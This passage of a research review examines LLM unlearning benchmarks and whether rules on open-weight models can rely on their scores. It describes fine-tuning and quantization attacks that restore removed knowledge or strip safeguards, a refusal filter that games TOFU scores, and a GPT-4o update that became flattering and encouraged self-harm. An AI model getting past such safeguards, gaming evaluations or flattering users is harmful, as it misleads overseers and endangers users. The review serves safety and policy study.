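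$$\text{no } \theta \text{ satisfies } F(\theta)\geq f,\quad U(\theta)\geq u,\quad R(\theta)\geq r$$

Comparisons test only a few values of $\theta$ in a space with billions of dimensions. They also mostly show that no method is best on every metric, which doesn't establish whether any method is good enough. A method that came second on every metric could still be adequate, and even one that led on all of them could be useless.

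In some cases, parameters that do well on every metric exist. On TOFU, the retain model has them by construction. For hazardous biology, models trained on filtered text seem to come close. It is still unclear whether a method can reach such parameters from a model that has already learned the material, using much less compute than retraining from scratch.

The trade-off is unavoidable only if a trained model holds target and harmless knowledge in the same parameters and no practical change can remove one and spare the other. Sharing parameters isn't enough by itself. For example, a model might store two numbers, $a=10$ and $b=4$, and read one fact as $x=(a+b)/2=7$ and another as $y=(a-b)/2=3$. Both facts depend on both numbers, yet changing the numbers to $a=3$ and $b=-3$ sets $x$ to 0 and leaves $y$ at 3. The loss becomes unavoidable only if the target is a third fact that the model reads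 as $x+y$, because changing the sum requires changing $x$ or $y$. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same distinction applies.

### Six kinds of indirect question

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, makes a broad case for the trade-off. It tested six methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from the Harry Potter books and from MQuAKE, a set of questions based on the public database Wikidata. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, task vectors and two newer ones, PALU and AS (attention shifting). PALU evens out the probabilities of the model's top choices at the start of a sensitive answer, and AS reduces the weight the network gives to important words in the forget set.

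The researchers wanted to know whether a model could still use a supposedly forgotten fact in an inference. They wrote six kinds of multi-hop question, which require combining several facts or steps of reasoning:

- following a chain of facts
- applying a general rule to a case
- recognising someone under another name
- finding what two things have in common
- eliminating alternatives
- reasoning back from a consequence that turned out false

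To name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, for example, a model must know that he was a citizen of France, which the question doesn't mention. The forgetting score is

$$\text{FQ}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

A negative score means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. Three recovery tests followed: sampling several answers to each question, repeating key words in the prompt, and quantizing the model to four bits. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on direct questions and three of the six kinds of multi-hop question. The last column shows the highest share of forgotten answers that any recovery test brought back, on direct or multi-hop questions.

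| Method | Direct | Chain | False consequence | Elimination | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 33.3% | 88.5% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 26.8% | 31.4% | 82.3% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 27.6% | 34.9% | 47.1% |
| PALU | 21.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% | 78.6% | 12.9% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 10.6% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| AS | 5.8% | −16.3% | −43.9% | 71.0% | 78.9% |

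The task-vector score falls from 63.5% on chains to 27.6% on false consequences, so results from only one kind of question could be badly misleading about the method. The lower score may not mean that knowledge survived, however. In one published false-consequence question, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, and the model has to say what follows. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could answer by logic alone. If many questions resemble this one, a low score partly means that the method left the model's reasoning intact. The negative scores also suggest that something besides knowledge affects the results, since unlearning can't have taught the AS model new facts.

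Qian and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with PALU. They report 93.0% forgetting and 87.1% robustness on MQuAKE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell to 49.9% of the original. The robustness figure is 100 minus the 12.9 in the recovery results. The forgetting figure doesn't match the main results, where PALU scores 21.0% on direct questions and at most 80.6% on any type of multi-hop question for this model. It can't be an average of those results either, because no method scores above 88.6% on any model. The data set for the main results isn't named, so the 93.0% may come from other data or another trained version, or it may be an error.

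The discrepancy matters because 93.0% would make PALU a clear case of trading reasoning ability for forgetting. In the main results, PALU forgot slightly less than RMU on direct questions, and less on five of the six kinds of multi-hop question. RMU kept 99.2% of its reasoning score. PALU's only advantage over RMU on this model would then be robustness, and part of that may come from damage, because a model that has lost half its reasoning score is also less likely to answer questions in a recovery test.

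Qian and colleagues call the pattern an "impossible triangle" but present their conclusions as evidence of a general trend, not a universal law. Their finding that quantization undid most of the forgetting from gradient ascent and NPO has independent support, since Zhang and colleagues had found much the same on MUSE. Other groups have had little time to repeat the more recent results on the six kinds of question.

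### Overlap between target and harmless knowledge

Some losses are unavoidable however a model stores its knowledge. If two harmless facts together imply the target, a model that keeps both and reasons well enough can work out the target. Suppose ordinary chemistry implied that an ingredient of tarvolin, the fictional gas, boils at ten degrees. A developer who wanted the model to forget the temperature limit would have to give up some of that chemistry or some reasoning ability. By contrast, the model may know nothing else that implies an invented author's birthplace. Whether the trade-off is avoidable can therefore depend on the target, so results on TOFU can't establish whether it is avoidable for chemistry.

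An experiment by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggests that part of the damage to harmless knowledge comes from how broadly an unlearning method reacts to words associated with the forget set. Such damage is often taken as a sign that the model stores the harmless knowledge together with the target. The researchers replaced one wrong option in each of a set of harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP training texts. Overall accuracy dropped by 12% for the original Zephyr-7B and by 27% after RMU. On college biology, the drops were 2% and 20%. The RMU model evidently still had much of the knowledge, since it did better on the unaltered questions.

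Better training data can reduce this kind of damage. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. They counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in answer to any of many differently worded questions, including indirect ones. They first trained the model on an older data set, then on their own, which includes harmless questions very close to the target. Some are about the space shuttle's earlier flights, and others only share a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean.

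With GradDiff, the new data lowered the share of facts still known from 16% to 4% and raised accuracy on other knowledge from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. The starting model and the method were the same, so the way the original model stored its knowledge can't have made the earlier losses unavoidable. With NPO, the share of facts still known fell from 96% to 12%, while accuracy on other knowledge fell by only one point. With RMU, however, all 25 facts were still known after training on either data set.

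This is good evidence that some reported trade-offs are avoidable, but it doesn't show that the model stores its knowledge of the disaster separately from its knowledge of the shuttle. The model may instead have learned a more precise rule about when to withhold an answer. Ataee and Triantafillou's internal measurements don't settle the question either, because damage inside the model had little relation to the test scores.

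### What the training objective rewards

Most methods minimise a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, so the objective itself allows a gain in forgetting to pay for a loss elsewhere. The balance also changes during training. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, analyse this for methods that train a model towards a fixed reply such as "No idea". A common choice of forget loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the desired reply and the model's predictions. Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead:

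$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the desired reply. The total size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q)\qquad\qquad \text{JSD: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

Before unlearning, $q$ is tiny because a model that can answer the question is unlikely to begin with "No idea". At $q=0.001$, the gradient of the forget loss has size 1.998 with KL and 0.007 with JSD. The retain loss measures drift from the original model, so both the loss and its gradient start at zero. The KL forget loss therefore changes the model sharply before the retain loss can counteract it, whereas the JSD gradient starts small and grows along with the retain gradient.

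The formulas don't prove that JensUn takes smaller steps, because AdamW, the training algorithm in these experiments, rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. The measured results are more convincing. Of 100 facts about five historical events, 1% remained after unlearning with the KL version and none remained with JensUn. A judge model also compared each unlearned model's general answers with the original model's. The win rate was 0.36 for KL and 0.48 for JensUn, where 0.5 means equal quality. In the KL run, quality fell early and never recovered. Forgetting was almost the same in both, so it didn't require the KL version's extra loss of quality.

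Longer training gives a similar result. JensUn's loss has a minimum, unlike that of plain gradient ascent. Doubling the number of JensUn steps raised its win rate to 0.53.

### Targets without clear borders

A method can also appear to face a trade-off because the benchmark's requirements conflict. Thaker and colleagues point out that some benchmarks specify their targets more precisely than others. TOFU's targets are exact, whereas WMDP's forget texts may never have been in the model's training data, and RWKU provides only a person's name.

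If a model is meant to forget Stephen King, evaluators could disagree about whether it should still know who wrote the novel behind the film *The Shining*. One could count a correct answer as a failure to forget, and another could count a wrong answer as lost utility. When a retain question depends on the target like this, successful unlearning should lower the retain score. The methods that Jin and colleagues tested on RWKU didn't do well on both the forget questions and the neighbouring facts. Thaker and colleagues think that good scores on both may not be fundamentally impossible, but warn that unclear metrics could make developers likely to fail.

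WMDP has the same difficulty with virology. RMU leaves a model with near-random accuracy on college-level virology questions, which WMDP counts as knowledge to keep, but a developer worried about biological weapons might want some of it removed. Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set determines what the forget set really covers, because a method can learn where to stop forgetting only from examples of what to keep.

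Testing forget and retain questions separately makes the task unrealistically easy. Thaker and colleagues wrote TOFU prompts that paired a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. Models trained to reject questions about forgotten authors tended to refuse both, so their utility fell sharply, although they had done well on the retained questions alone. Gradient ascent's scores were stable but lower to begin with. Singh and colleagues later found independent support for testing the two together, because placing a few retain questions and answers before a forget question sometimes brought out answers that had seemed forgotten.

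Thaker and colleagues also built a system with almost perfect TOFU scores for both forgetting and utility. It searches each question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. It refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions and answered every retain question correctly. The filter removed no knowledge from the model, so anyone with the parameters could run the model without it. The two scores therefore don't have to conflict, but a system can do well on both by exploiting the test, and only a robustness test would reveal this.

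### Tuning for one score

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that almost half used one of five popular benchmarks, which gives researchers a strong incentive to tune methods to those benchmarks. One method used a classifier trained to recognise hazardous WMDP questions. The classifier had learned to rely on a standard opening phrase, which contained the word "college" for the harmless subjects. Without the phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

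A method tuned for one score can look weak on others even when the scores have no underlying conflict. The choice of score can also change which method ranks higher, as when GradDiff and SimNPO traded places on TOFU once the ranking left out privacy. On RWKU's forget questions, Singh and colleagues found GradDiff just ahead of JensUn by ROUGE, with 1.6 against 1.8 (lower is better). The order reversed when they replaced ROUGE with a judge model and counted an answer as known if any of several wordings of the question brought it out, with GradDiff scoring 22.1% and JensUn 6.1%.

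No method moved more than one place in these rankings, and GradDiff and JensUn had nearly tied under ROUGE. The size of the gap changed much more than the order. The comparison changed both the judge and the number of wordings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The judge seems sound because it agreed closely with six people on 360 answers.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

If two methods sacrifice different amounts of utility, one way to compare them is to remove that difference first. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the parameters from before and after unlearning:

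$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Unlearning methods can be compared by blending the original model with the unlearned one, where $\alpha=0$ gives the original model and $\alpha=1$ the unlearned one. Each method is compared at the largest $\alpha$ at which the model keeps a fixed share of its original extraction strength on the data it should remember, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. This makes retention roughly equal, so the methods can be ranked on forgetting alone. In tests, both forgetting and retention changed smoothly with $\alpha$, whereas small changes in training settings could have large, erratic effects.

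Calibrating unlearned models to keep their other knowledge reveals differences between methods that had looked equally thorough. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten TOFU authors, its extraction strength on the target started at 0.77. Plain gradient ascent reduced it almost to zero, but it rose to 0.70 after calibration. With a version of gradient ascent that adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, it was 0.10 after calibration.

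Even so, no method was best in every comparison. Wang and colleagues made twelve comparisons, covering two models, three forget-set sizes, and both original and reworded questions. GradDiff had the lowest target score in five, plain gradient ascent in three, and NPO and the version with the drift penalty in two each. Holding utility fixed therefore doesn't remove all the disagreement, and the remaining differences depend on the model, the data and the wording of the questions.

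The calibration is also approximate. On the original wording, published retention scores range from 85% to 101% of the original model's score, so some methods fell below the intended minimum. A method that kept 85% had more latitude to remove targeted knowledge than one that kept 95%.

Simple tuning sometimes improved both forgetting and retention. With the drift penalty and ten authors to forget, stopping training earlier lowered the target score on Llama-2-7B from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised retention from 0.72 to 0.79. On reworded questions, forgetting also improved, but retention fell from 0.48 to 0.45. The untuned version was evidently some way short of the best available trade-off, and the same may be true of many methods in published tables.

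Dorna and colleagues, and later Lee, Kim and Jo, tested part of this framework and also found extraction strength to be one of the most reliable metrics. They didn't test the mixing of parameters, and the main experiments by Wang and colleagues used only TOFU and two fairly small models. Calibration also doesn't equalise robustness. Mixing moves the parameters back towards the original model, and quantization tends to erase small changes, so the removed knowledge could be easier to restore after calibration than before.

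### A method with strong results on all three

JensUn more directly challenges the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable, because Singh and colleagues report strong forgetting, utility and robustness for this one method. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the 100 historical facts. A fact counts as known if the model gives it in response to any wording of the question. The last column shows results after the researchers trained the unlearned model further on the retain questions, which don't contain the forgotten facts.

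| Method | Facts still known | Related facts kept | MMLU | Win rate | Facts known after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 | – |
| GradDiff | 2% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 | 53% |
| KL version | 1% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 | 23% |

JensUn doesn't lead in every column. RMU kept more related facts, and the KL version scored slightly higher on MMLU. JensUn is also no more robust than RMU in this table, since further training brought back 23% of the facts.

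The claim of near-irreversible forgetting depends on the version with twice as many unlearning steps. After further training on the retain questions, that version recalled only 3% of the facts, and quantizing it to four bits restored no forgotten facts. Doubling the steps barely helped the other three methods in the table. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten facts about two of the five events and tested it on the other three. It correctly answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. It resisted relearning much more than models treated with other methods did in a similar test by Deeb and Roger, although the facts and models differ.

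Peleg and colleagues have since tested JensUn with more varied questions, but they belong to the same research group, so the test isn't independent. A JensUn model trained on the older data revealed none of the 25 Challenger facts when asked directly, but it revealed 12% when the test also included reversed questions, which gave the fact and asked for the event. It could no longer answer any of the test questions about the shuttle itself, although the original model had answered 44% of them correctly. When trained on the newer data, JensUn revealed none of the facts under any wording and scored 49.1% on other knowledge, compared with 51.1% for the original model. These results are strong, but the target was small and well defined.

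The findings of Qian and colleagues don't contradict the JensUn results, because JensUn wasn't among the six methods they tested. Testing the two claims fairly would require running JensUn on the six kinds of question and the three recovery tests.

Success on a hundred facts may not extend to a whole field of knowledge. When Singh and colleagues doubled the number of people to forget in RWKU from ten to twenty without changing the settings, the model could still answer 16.9% of the questions about them, up from 6.1%. Retention held up, and new settings might have restored the forgetting. But virology contains far more facts than twenty biographies, and many of them follow from biology that the model is supposed to keep.

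## Whether rules can rest on these benchmarks

A regulator who wanted models to lose hazardous knowledge, or to keep refusing after tampering, would need a way to check the result, and benchmark scores are the obvious candidate. Officials have begun to ask for this kind of evidence, but the most detailed official text to do so, a European code of practice, doesn't set a required score.

### Laws, codes and proposals

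The binding rules closest to the subject are in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers must test these models adversarially and assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't mention unlearning or tamper resistance. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules for new general-purpose models from 2026 and for existing ones from 2027.

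Most of the detail is in a voluntary text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, but not Meta or Alibaba, which develop Llama and Qwen, two of the three model families in TamperBench. The Act would still cover any Meta or Alibaba models that carry systemic risk.

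Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer plans to release the model, but the Code doesn't define "sufficiently". The measure's examples of mitigations include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and holding back the parameters at first, but not unlearning. An appendix requires developers to test whether their mitigations withstand such attacks, and to test more deeply the more the release decision depends on those mitigations. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

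Benchmark scores directly affect a developer's duties in one case. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. This is close to dominance, with lower capability counting as better. If two models are equally capable and chance alone decides which scores higher, the new model will score lower on all of five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time. The permitted margin makes the condition easier to meet, but a developer still has a reason to choose few benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

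On data protection, Ren and colleagues point to Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent. Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that policymakers often expect unlearning both to remove someone's data from a model and to stop the model from producing similar text. Removing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce such text, since it may have learned enough from other sources, and suppressing the text leaves the data in place. Lawmakers therefore have to specify which of the two a law requires before anyone can choose a benchmark for it.

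*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US national standards institute, NIST, is a second draft of voluntary guidelines on how developers should measure and reduce the risk of misuse. NIST accepted comments on it until March 15, 2025. One of its three stated legal bases was Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in the month the draft was published. The draft describes safeguards as often brittle and the methods for evaluating them as nascent.

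The British government's advice is more specific about open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists careful selection of training data and audits by people with full access to the model among the most important measures. It also calls testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. These are the best guesses of the institute's technical staff, some of whose colleagues worked on the filtering study that supports the first recommendation. Another of the institute's publications explains that so much depends on the model itself because content filters, access controls and later updates are largely infeasible once the parameters are public.

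Researchers have gone further in naming the techniques. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, including how to make unlearning resist tampering and how to test models under tampering. It covers only technical safeguards, not governance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, supports open release where developers and governments can manage the risks, and calls for turning safety standards into policy. Neither work has legal force.

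### The argument for relying on scores

Suppose a rule allowed the release of a model only if its hazard score stayed below some limit after tampering. For a pass to show that release is acceptable, five premises have to hold:

1. The score tracks the hazard.
2. The score survives any change to the model that a real actor can afford.
3. Different metrics and judges lead to the same verdict.
4. Results from small test models hold for large ones.
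5. Some threshold corresponds to an acceptable risk.

A rule could still be useful if one of them failed, for instance as a way to stop the worst releases.

### From a score to a hazard

The best arguments for treating a benchmark score as a measure of hazard are that a model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have and that hazard can rarely be measured more directly. Nobody can responsibly test a model by asking volunteers to build a chemical weapon, and NIST notes in its draft that imitating attackers realistically may be too dangerous or unethical, so some kind of proxy is unavoidable.

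NIST also cautions that performance on one task may reveal little about performance on another, even when the two look related. An inexpensive early benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic testing doesn't confirm. Missing a real danger is more serious. A model that has unlearned the temperature for tarvolin would fail an exam on it but might still find it with a search tool. Casper and colleagues expect the missing knowledge to make the search somewhat harder, because human experts are better than other people at searching for answers in their field. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

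Barez and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. If the hazard lies in the combination, no list of forbidden facts captures it, so a model could score at chance on questions about every listed fact and still help someone cause harm.

A regulator could use the benchmark only as a screen, with a high score leading to more realistic tests. Those tests would correct the false alarms that concern NIST, but not the missed hazards, because a model with a low score would never undergo them. The screen therefore has to test the model at its most capable, with search tools and after fine-tuning. The European Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities are consistent with this, since they mention both tools and fine-tuning.

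### What an attacker can afford

Casper and colleagues report that defences do much worse in outside tests than their developers claim. Papers that introduce a defence often say it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack such defences, they can confirm resistance to at most around several hundred steps, and leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

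The comparison mixes two units, however. Hossain and colleagues repeat it with both figures in steps, but the original sets examples against steps, and one step usually processes a whole batch of examples:

$$\text{steps}=\frac{\text{examples}\times\text{passes through the data}}{\text{batch size}}$$

With 32 examples in a batch, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 313 steps. A defence that withstood this would have withstood several hundred steps, which is what the outside testers found. Part of the gap may therefore be an artefact, but nobody can say how much without the batch sizes. Stronger evidence against the defences is that outsiders have broken even those designed to resist tampering. Che and colleagues did so in at most 16 steps. The evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Casper is also a co-author of that study, TamperBench and *Deep Ignorance*.

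The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the best evidence that a low score can last, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only aim to make that fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

Tests of open-weight models should assume the budget of the best-equipped person who would be willing to share a model with its safeguards removed, rather than the cost to a typical user. If one person spends €10,000 removing a safeguard and publishes the result, and a thousand people use it, the cost is only €10 per user. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

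The premise is easier to defend for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company controls access and fine-tuning and can correct mistakes. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

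### Metrics, judges and verdicts

StrongREJECT scores agree well with human ratings and tend to rise along with other measures of harmfulness. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT scores after tampering correlated with increases on JailbreakBench (0.71), SafetyGap (0.66) and PolicyEval (0.54). A regulator could take this as evidence that the choice of test matters little.

Correlations of this size leave a lot of room for disagreement. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they order a random pair of models differently with probability

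$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho$$

This is 25% at 0.71 and 32% at 0.54. On that assumption, StrongREJECT and PolicyEval would differ in almost a third of cases on which of two tampered models had become more harmful.

A rule only has to pass or fail each model, not rank them, and pass-or-fail results can be more stable than rankings. Every model in TamperBench had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, so all of them would have failed a limit of 0.5 by a wide margin, and a somewhat different judge would probably have changed little. Disagreement between judges matters near the limit, which is where a partly successful defence is likely to be. If the limit were a lenient 0.75 on average harmfulness after malicious attacks, the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CRL would fail under TamperBench's main judge, which scored it 0.85, and pass under the second, which scored it 0.70. A regulator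 could require a pass from both judges, which would guard against an error by one of them but not against a fault they share, such as crediting confident answers that are wrong.

### Small models and large ones

Most published tests use models with one to eight billion parameters, and a few extend to 32 or 70 billion. The models that worry regulators are usually larger. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetical operations. A common estimate of the training cost of a standard network is

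$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with eight billion parameters would reach the threshold only after about 208 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion after about 24 trillion. Developers typically train on trillions or tens of trillions of tokens, so the eight-billion-parameter models in these tests would be far below the threshold.

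The chairs of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models and ask the Commission to update it. If the Commission raises the threshold, the gap between the models researchers test and the models the law covers will widen.

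In TamperBench's smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no harder to tamper with than their eight-billion-parameter relatives. This gives some support for expecting safeguards that fail on small models to fail on larger ones too, but success may not carry over. Filtering training data worked well on models with 6.9 billion parameters, whereas Casper and colleagues report that one way of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They caution that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. They also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

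A rule can avoid the need to extrapolate from small models by requiring tests of the model the developer wants to release, as the Code does. Extrapolation then matters mainly to developers, who have to choose a defence before they know how it will perform at full size. It would also matter to regulators if they drew up a list of approved methods, but the evidence from small models is too weak to support such a list.

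Testing the actual model takes a lot of time and compute. TamperBench uses 40 settings for each of eight fine-tuning attacks, or 320 runs per model. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. To finish in that time, a team following TamperBench would have to complete 16 runs a day, on a model that might be many times larger than those TamperBench tested. Few developers have done anything comparable. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

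### From a threshold to an acceptable risk

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would leave open how much knowledge is too much. NIST defines its subject as marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do. Its draft points out that serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. If the tasks are independent, the chance that an attacker completes all of them is

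$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of completing task $i$. Suppose making tarvolin takes five tasks and a novice has an even chance at each. The novice succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that supplies the missing temperature and makes one task certain raises this to about 6%. For a trained chemist who already had a 95% chance at that task, the same answer increases the overall chance by only about a twentieth of its previous value. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases, but the added risk depends on who is asking, what materials they can get, and how many people try.

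The Code handles this by making developers set their own limits. For each of the main risks, they must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or someone bypasses the safeguards. The AI Office can then inspect their reasoning, but the Code doesn't establish how a score relates to the probability of harm. The developers who propose the limits also have a commercial interest in selling their models.

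A relative threshold doesn't need that link. If a new model is no more capable than one already available, it probably adds little risk, and the Code's comparison with a "safe reference model" follows this logic. But a model can qualify as a reference because it was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The comparison then shows that the new model is no worse than the old one, but not that anyone measured the old one's risk. The comparison also doesn't help when a model is more capable than any reference and relies on unlearning to hold back part of that capability.

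### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long required them. An AI developer can base a safety case on inability, arguing that the model couldn't provide enough help to cause a particular harm, whatever its users ask. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to the harm, chooses tests that cover the help an attacker would need, tries seriously to draw out the model's abilities, and argues that the results fall short of what the attacker needs.

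The Code requires something similar in the report that a developer must send to the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For an unlearned open-weight model, these would include a better relearning method or the publication of a suitable set of training texts. Either might appear a year after release, when the developer can no longer recall the model.

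Refusal can't support an argument from inability, because a refusing model has the ability and declines to use it. Unlearning can support one only if the knowledge stays inaccessible after tampering. Let $M$ be the model, $A(b)$ the set of changes and added tools that an attacker with budget $b$ could use, and $h$ the help that the resulting system gives. The developer has to show that

$$\max_{a\in A(b)} h(a(M)) < h^{*}$$

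where $h^{*}$ is the least help that would make a dangerous difference. Testers can try only some of the changes in $A(b)$, so the highest value they find is a lower limit on the true maximum. A single successful attack refutes the claim, while failed attacks support it only as far as they cover the possibilities.

That support is easy to overestimate. If testers try 40 randomly chosen settings of an attack and all of them fail, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 7% of all settings working. If 7% did work, an attacker who also tried 40 random settings would have about a 95% chance of finding one that worked. Testers therefore need to try considerably more settings than the attacker they have in mind. A guided search like TamperBench's should do better than random choice, but it covers only the kinds of attack included in the test. Casper and colleagues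 list several others that researchers have not yet tried as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant training, such as pruning, merging two models, and training a new model on the old one's outputs.

The argument is most convincing for a model that never learned the material, because a tester then doesn't have to show that hidden knowledge can't be recovered. The argument must still cover a model with a search tool or a textbook in its prompt, and known defences against that kind of help fail when the model is tampered with.

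### Four ways to write a rule

A rule could set a single pass mark, require a minimum on each of several scores, specify the resources of the attack a model must withstand, or leave testing to independent evaluators. These options can be combined, and each deals with a different weakness.

| Form of rule | What the developer must show | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
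| Single pass mark | One score, such as WMDP accuracy, is below a limit | Release of a model that openly has the knowledge | A broken model, or one with suppressed knowledge, can pass |
| Profile of minimum scores | Forgetting, retained ability and robustness each reach a minimum | Making up for a failure on one score with a success on another | Perhaps no available method can pass |
| Stated attack budget | The limits hold after any attack within a given cost, time and amount of data | Claims based on weak attacks | Attacks become cheaper, and attackers share results |
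| Independent testing | Outside evaluators with full access confirm the result | A developer's choice of convenient tests | Evaluators may share the developer's blind spots |

A single pass mark is the easiest rule to apply and the easiest to exploit. Gradient ascent would satisfy a limit on WMDP accuracy by reducing a model to guessing, which a regulator might accept because a useless model is harmless and no company would want to sell it. The greater danger is a model that is damaged just enough to pass and recovers both its usefulness and its hazardous knowledge when a user fine-tunes it. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to satisfy evaluations with superficial safeguards. A pass mark is therefore better used to trigger closer examination than to permit release.

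A profile of minimum scores makes such damage visible. It can also protect people who need the neighbouring knowledge, such as doctors and biologists. The European Commission's Code encourages this by recognising methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But demanding minimums may exclude every method. None of the 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested on Llama-3.1-8B would have met a fairly modest pair of requirements for forgetting and ordinary biology, even before tampering. A rule that no method can satisfy amounts to a ban on releasing models with the hazardous knowledge. Legislators may have good reasons for such a ban, but they should adopt it openly rather than through the choice of test scores.

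Stating an attack budget would give "sufficiently robust" a definite meaning. The Code already does something similar for theft, requiring developers to protect unreleased parameters against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The Code has no equivalent for people who modify a model after release. At €50 per run, €1 million would pay for 20,000 fine-tuning runs. That budget may be too high for a tampering test, because many people who misuse open-weight models have far less money and skill than the thieves the Code describes. But one capable group can publish its modified model for everyone else, which is a reason to set the budget well above what an ordinary user would spend.

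The budget must also be in comparable units. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, steps, computing power and effort as competing measures. Cost and time are the most meaningful to a regulator, but they change as hardware improves. A complete statement would therefore add the amount and source of the training text and the number of settings tried, so that others could recalculate the cost later.

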